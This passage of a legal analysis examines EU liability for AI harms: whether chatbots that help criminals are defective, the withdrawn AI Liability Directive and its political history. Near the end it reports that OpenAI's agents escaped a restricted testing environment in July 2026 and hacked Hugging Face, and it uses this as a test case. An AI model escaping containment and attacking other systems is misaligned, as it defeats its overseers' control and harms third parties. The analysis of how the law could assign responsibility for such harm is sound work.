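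Recital 55 also weakens the developer's position. Its example is a security flaw, which makes a product unsafe because criminals may exploit it. That example would make no sense if unlawful behaviour had no bearing on defect. The developer can answer that a hacker attacks the product while a criminal user only uses it, and that the directive lists cybersecurity as a separate factor. The wording can be read to allow this distinction, but it is hard to justify to the injured stranger, who had no more control over the user than over a hacker.

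The knife comparison is also weaker than it looks, because developers can make models that refuse many dangerous requests, while any useful knife can cut people. The better view is that a model is defective if it readily helps with a serious and well-known kind of misuse that comparable models refuse. It is probably not defective if the user needed skill and persistence to defeat reasonable safeguards, or if the request looked innocent. The Federal Court of Justice held that the public cannot expect absolute safety. In intermediate cases, the outcome will depend on what safeguards could achieve when the model left its developer's control or, if the developer could still update it, at the time of the crime.

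A stranger with a good argument about safeguards may still face the separate objection that information is not a product. That objection is strongest if the model only gave the user information, and weaker if it acted as an agent and carried out part of the crime.

### Whether a crime breaks the causal link

The stranger also has to show that the missing safeguard helped cause the injury. If the user had already planned the attack and learned nothing useful from the model, the claim fails. It may also fail if the user would easily have found the same help elsewhere. The conversation record will often be the main evidence, and the developer may have to disclose it.

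Even if the attack would not have happened without the model, national law may require a closer link between the defect and the injury. The directive does not define causation. The European Law Institute notes that member states may apply their own tests, such as whether the harm was foreseeable or sufficiently direct, as long as the directive remains effective. The Court of Justice set that limit in a 2017 vaccine case. National law also governs cases where software only prompts someone to make a harmful decision.

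On one view, a national court may hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link. Article 13(1) applies only when the defect and the third party both cause the damage, so if the court treats the criminal as the sole legal cause, there is no liability for the rule to preserve. Supporters of this view can add that the legislators chose not to define causation.

The opposing view is that this would let national courts take away what Article 13(1) guarantees. A court that rejects every claim in which a criminal intervened in practice disallows liability because of a third party's act. It would also reject the claim in recital 55's example, where better security should have prevented the crime.

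The second view is more convincing against a blanket rule, which would probably fail the Court of Justice's test of effectiveness, but it does not remove national tests of causation altogether. A court can reasonably ask whether the crime was the kind of event that the missing safeguard should have prevented. If a model helps a user who has openly said he wants to injure someone, the injury is exactly that kind of event, and his decision to go ahead should not release the developer. The European Law Institute cites a supporting principle from a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller. The principle treats people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of how the software operates, but excludes risks that come only from displayed content, such as advice in a video. A national court could still reject a claim if the user used ordinary help, such as a translation, in a crime that nobody could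 have foreseen.

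## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Victims of harm that the revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover have to sue under other rules, which often require them to prove fault. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make this easier when an AI system was involved. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) now want to revive it, partly because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

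The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022, COM(2022) 496) dealt only with evidence. It would not have created any new right to compensation, and national law would still have decided what counts as fault and which losses a victim can recover. A victim normally has to show that somebody's careless act caused the harm, and the Commission thought this could be nearly impossible when an opaque AI system stood between the act and the harm.

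### Disclosure and the presumption

If an employer's AI system rejected a woman's job application because of her sex, Article 3 of the proposal would have let her ask the employer or the system's developer for the relevant records. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before suing anyone, as long as she had enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. Once she had sued, she could also have sought evidence from a company she was not suing, after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The 2024 directive does not provide for disclosure before a lawsuit or from companies that are not being sued, although national law may.

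If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. But Article 3 would have applied only to "high-risk" AI systems. The AI Act puts recruitment tools in that category, but usually not general chatbots.

Article 4 contained a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. It had three conditions:

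1. The claimant proves the defendant's fault, or the court presumes it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant proves that the output led to the damage.

If the developer had trained the screening tool on data that fell short of the AI Act's quality standards, the court could have presumed that the bad data led to the rejection. The developer could then have tried to show that the data made no difference. A failure to file paperwork with a regulator would not have justified the same presumption, because filing doesn't protect applicants from discrimination.

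For developers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act duties, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity, could trigger the presumption. It also did not apply if the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For all other AI, the court first had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult.

### Which claims it would have helped

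The 2024 directive covers claims by private individuals against manufacturers and certain other suppliers. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the withdrawn proposal would have covered claims against any person whose fault influenced the AI system, for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies could also have brought claims under it.

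The withdrawn directive would have helped the job applicant more against the developer than against the employer. The Court of Justice has held since 1990 that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault, so she would not have needed help proving the employer's fault.

Businesses that only use AI are a clearer case. A courier firm might send a delivery robot outside the area the robot's instructions allow, and the robot might knock down a pedestrian. The robot may not be defective, and the firm is not its manufacturer, so the 2024 directive gives the pedestrian no claim against the firm. Under the proposal, she would have had to prove that the firm ignored the instructions and that the robot's action injured her. The court could then have presumed that the firm's breach led to the robot's action.

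Recital 15, however, excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given the human information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a court can trace the harm to the human decision, just as it would without AI. The exclusion was broad enough to cover hiring by the many employers that use AI to rank candidates and leave the choice to a recruiter.

In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone objects that people often follow such recommendations without scrutinising them. She suggests that courts could have narrowed the exclusion by following the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as a decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant could have used that argument, but she would have had to prove how heavily the recruiter relied on the ranking, and the employer holds most of the evidence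 for that.

### Little help against criminal misuse

The proposal would have done much less for a stranger whom a user injures with a chatbot's help. To win against the developer, the stranger has to show that the developer was careless about safeguards, that this carelessness is why the model helped, and that the help led to the injury. The presumption covered only the link between the carelessness and the model's help, which is often the easiest part to prove. For example, if a developer never trained its model to refuse requests for help with violence, that omission easily explains why the model complied.

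The main difficulty is the link between the model's help and the injury, because a criminal's free decision comes between them. Article 4 left the claimant to prove that link and left national law to decide whether the crime broke it. The proposal also had no counterpart to Article 13(1) of the 2024 directive, and it expressly left the division of liability among several wrongdoers to national law.

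Recital 15 would probably have excluded many of these cases. A user who asks a chatbot how to make a poison, and then poisons somebody, is a human acting on information. Frattone's argument from *SCHUFA* doesn't fit this case well, since the user had decided on the crime before asking. It fits better if a chatbot talked an unstable user into violence. The exclusion would not have applied if the user had told an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers and the agent had done it, because the agent's own actions would have caused the damage.

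Even then, the hospital could not have used Article 3 to get the developer's records unless the agent counted as a high-risk system. For physical injuries caused by criminals, the 2024 directive is therefore the stronger law if the victim can prove a defect.

### How the proposal failed

Parliament had originally asked for more than the Commission proposed. In October 2020, it adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission replied in its proposal that the AI products that might justify strict liability were not yet widely available. It planned to reconsider the question five years after the transposition deadline.

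The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, records slow progress. Lawmakers suspended work until they had adopted the AI Act, and resumed after the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. On 19 September 2024, Parliament's research service published a study that recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI. It also favoured replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for all software, which would apply directly in every member state. In January 2025, Voss, who was now steering the file through the legal affairs committee as rapporteur, planned to publish a draft report in June. He expected the committee to vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament a month later.

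On 11 February 2025, the Commission published a work programme that listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Voss called this a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The rapporteur for Parliament's internal market committee, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, had argued in January that the directive was premature and unnecessary. In May the committee agreed and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejection.

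The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. Parliament could still have challenged it before the Court of Justice, but on 3 December the legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the centre-right firmly opposed a lawsuit and that progressive members gave way to avoid harming their case in another one. A challenge may have had little chance of success anyway, as Frattone had expected the Court to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

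### Why the Commission gave up

Officially, the Commission withdrew the proposal because national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, would not agree. This was a prediction, as the negotiations had not yet reached a deadlock. The Council had held only preliminary discussions more than two years after the proposal, which gives the explanation some support, but for most of that time everybody was waiting for the AI Act. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had said that it wanted to continue.

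Opponents also argued that existing laws were sufficient. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, said that product liability and national law gave consumers enough ways to claim. A victim of AI discrimination can already sue, but this does not answer the Commission's 2022 point that she may be unable to prove her case.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the legal affairs committee a different reason for the withdrawal in April 2025. According to Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, she said the directive would not have produced uniform rules because member states implement directives in different ways. She also wanted to put the AI Act fully into effect before proposing anything new. Her point about uniformity is fair, since the proposal let each state keep rules more favourable to victims. But it is a reason to propose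 a regulation, as the think tank CEPS urged that February in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025). Without any EU law, the 27 national systems continue to differ.

The suspicion of American pressure rests mostly on timing. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports the EU's denial and Virkkunen's explanation that the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape. Frattone thinks that US opposition may have played a part, but that the proposal was already in trouble. This seems right, since Złotowski's objections came before the summit and the Commission had enough reasons within Europe to withdraw the proposal. Vance's speech may have made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence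 that it did.

### The case for strict liability

Some supporters of AI liability rules also disliked the proposal. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, compared four options in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the legal affairs committee published that July. He concluded that keeping the proposal unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. In his view, to earn the presumption, claimants would have to prove so much that national courts would soon turn to more familiar rules. Europe would then have the same patchwork of national rules as before, plus a directive that stood in the way of a better law.

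Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk AI. A victim would claim against a single operator, the party that controls the system and benefits economically from its use. She would not have to prove fault or a defect, which would avoid most disputes over disclosure and presumptions. The operator would insure against claims, include the cost in its prices, and recover money from other companies in the supply chain where it could. If lawmakers rejected strict liability, Bertolini thought a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems would still improve on the status quo.

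This would solve the applicant's problem far more simply than the proposal would. But most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation in 2021 and 2022 thought strict liability was disproportionate, and Frattone has the same worry about imposing it on non-expert users. The rule would also do little about crime committed with a general chatbot, which is usually not a high-risk system. Lawmakers could extend the rule to such models, but they would then have to decide whether the operator is the company that runs the chatbot or the criminal who uses it.

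### The dispute of October 2026

The withdrawal came up again in Parliament on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

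Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. Her answer doesn't address compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that its fines can punish a company without paying the victim anything. Views within the centre-right also differ. In the same debate Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's political group, proposed international AI inspections that would include liability requirements.

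Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the Commission, saying it had supported the AI Liability Directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council". *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) also reports that he pointed to the AI Act and the 2024 Product Liability Directive as covering "certain aspects" of liability.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

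In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article which said that the break-in fell into a grey area for enforcement because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Several MEPs, including van Sparrentak, Benifei and Voss, have said that such incidents point to gaps in the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, described their concern in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), saying that European businesses are not fully protected when big AI companies' experiments cause harm.

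Suppose the same thing happens to a small software company in Lyon in 2027. The company would have to prove under national law that the developer was careless in containing its agents, because companies cannot claim under the 2024 directive. Even if they could, the developer could argue that it had not yet placed the model on the market or put it into service.

The withdrawn proposal would have made that somewhat easier. It covered claims by companies, and recital 15 would not have blocked this one, because the agents acted without an intervening human decision. If the court found it excessively difficult to prove why the agents attacked, it could have presumed that the poor containment caused the attack. But the company would still have had to prove a breach of a duty of care, and the AI Act's exemption for testing would have made such a duty harder to find. Article 3 would have given the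 company access to the developer's logs only if the agents counted as a high-risk system.

The old proposal would also have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in. Voss had planned for a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026, and member states would then have had two years from the law's entry into force to transpose it. The law would have applied only to damage that occurred after that period, so not before 2028. The break-in is a better argument for a new law, like the one van Sparrentak wants, than for reviving the 2022 proposal. According to Stanciuc's article, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

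When the Commission withdrew the proposal, it said it would assess whether a new one was warranted. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), a press release of 10 November from Parliament's liberal group, suggests the assessment should consider how easily families can seek redress when a child is harmed. Later that month, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, but these concerned safety practices rather than compensation. MEPs have also called for the directive's revival in written question E-10-2026-003743. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published reply or new proposal.
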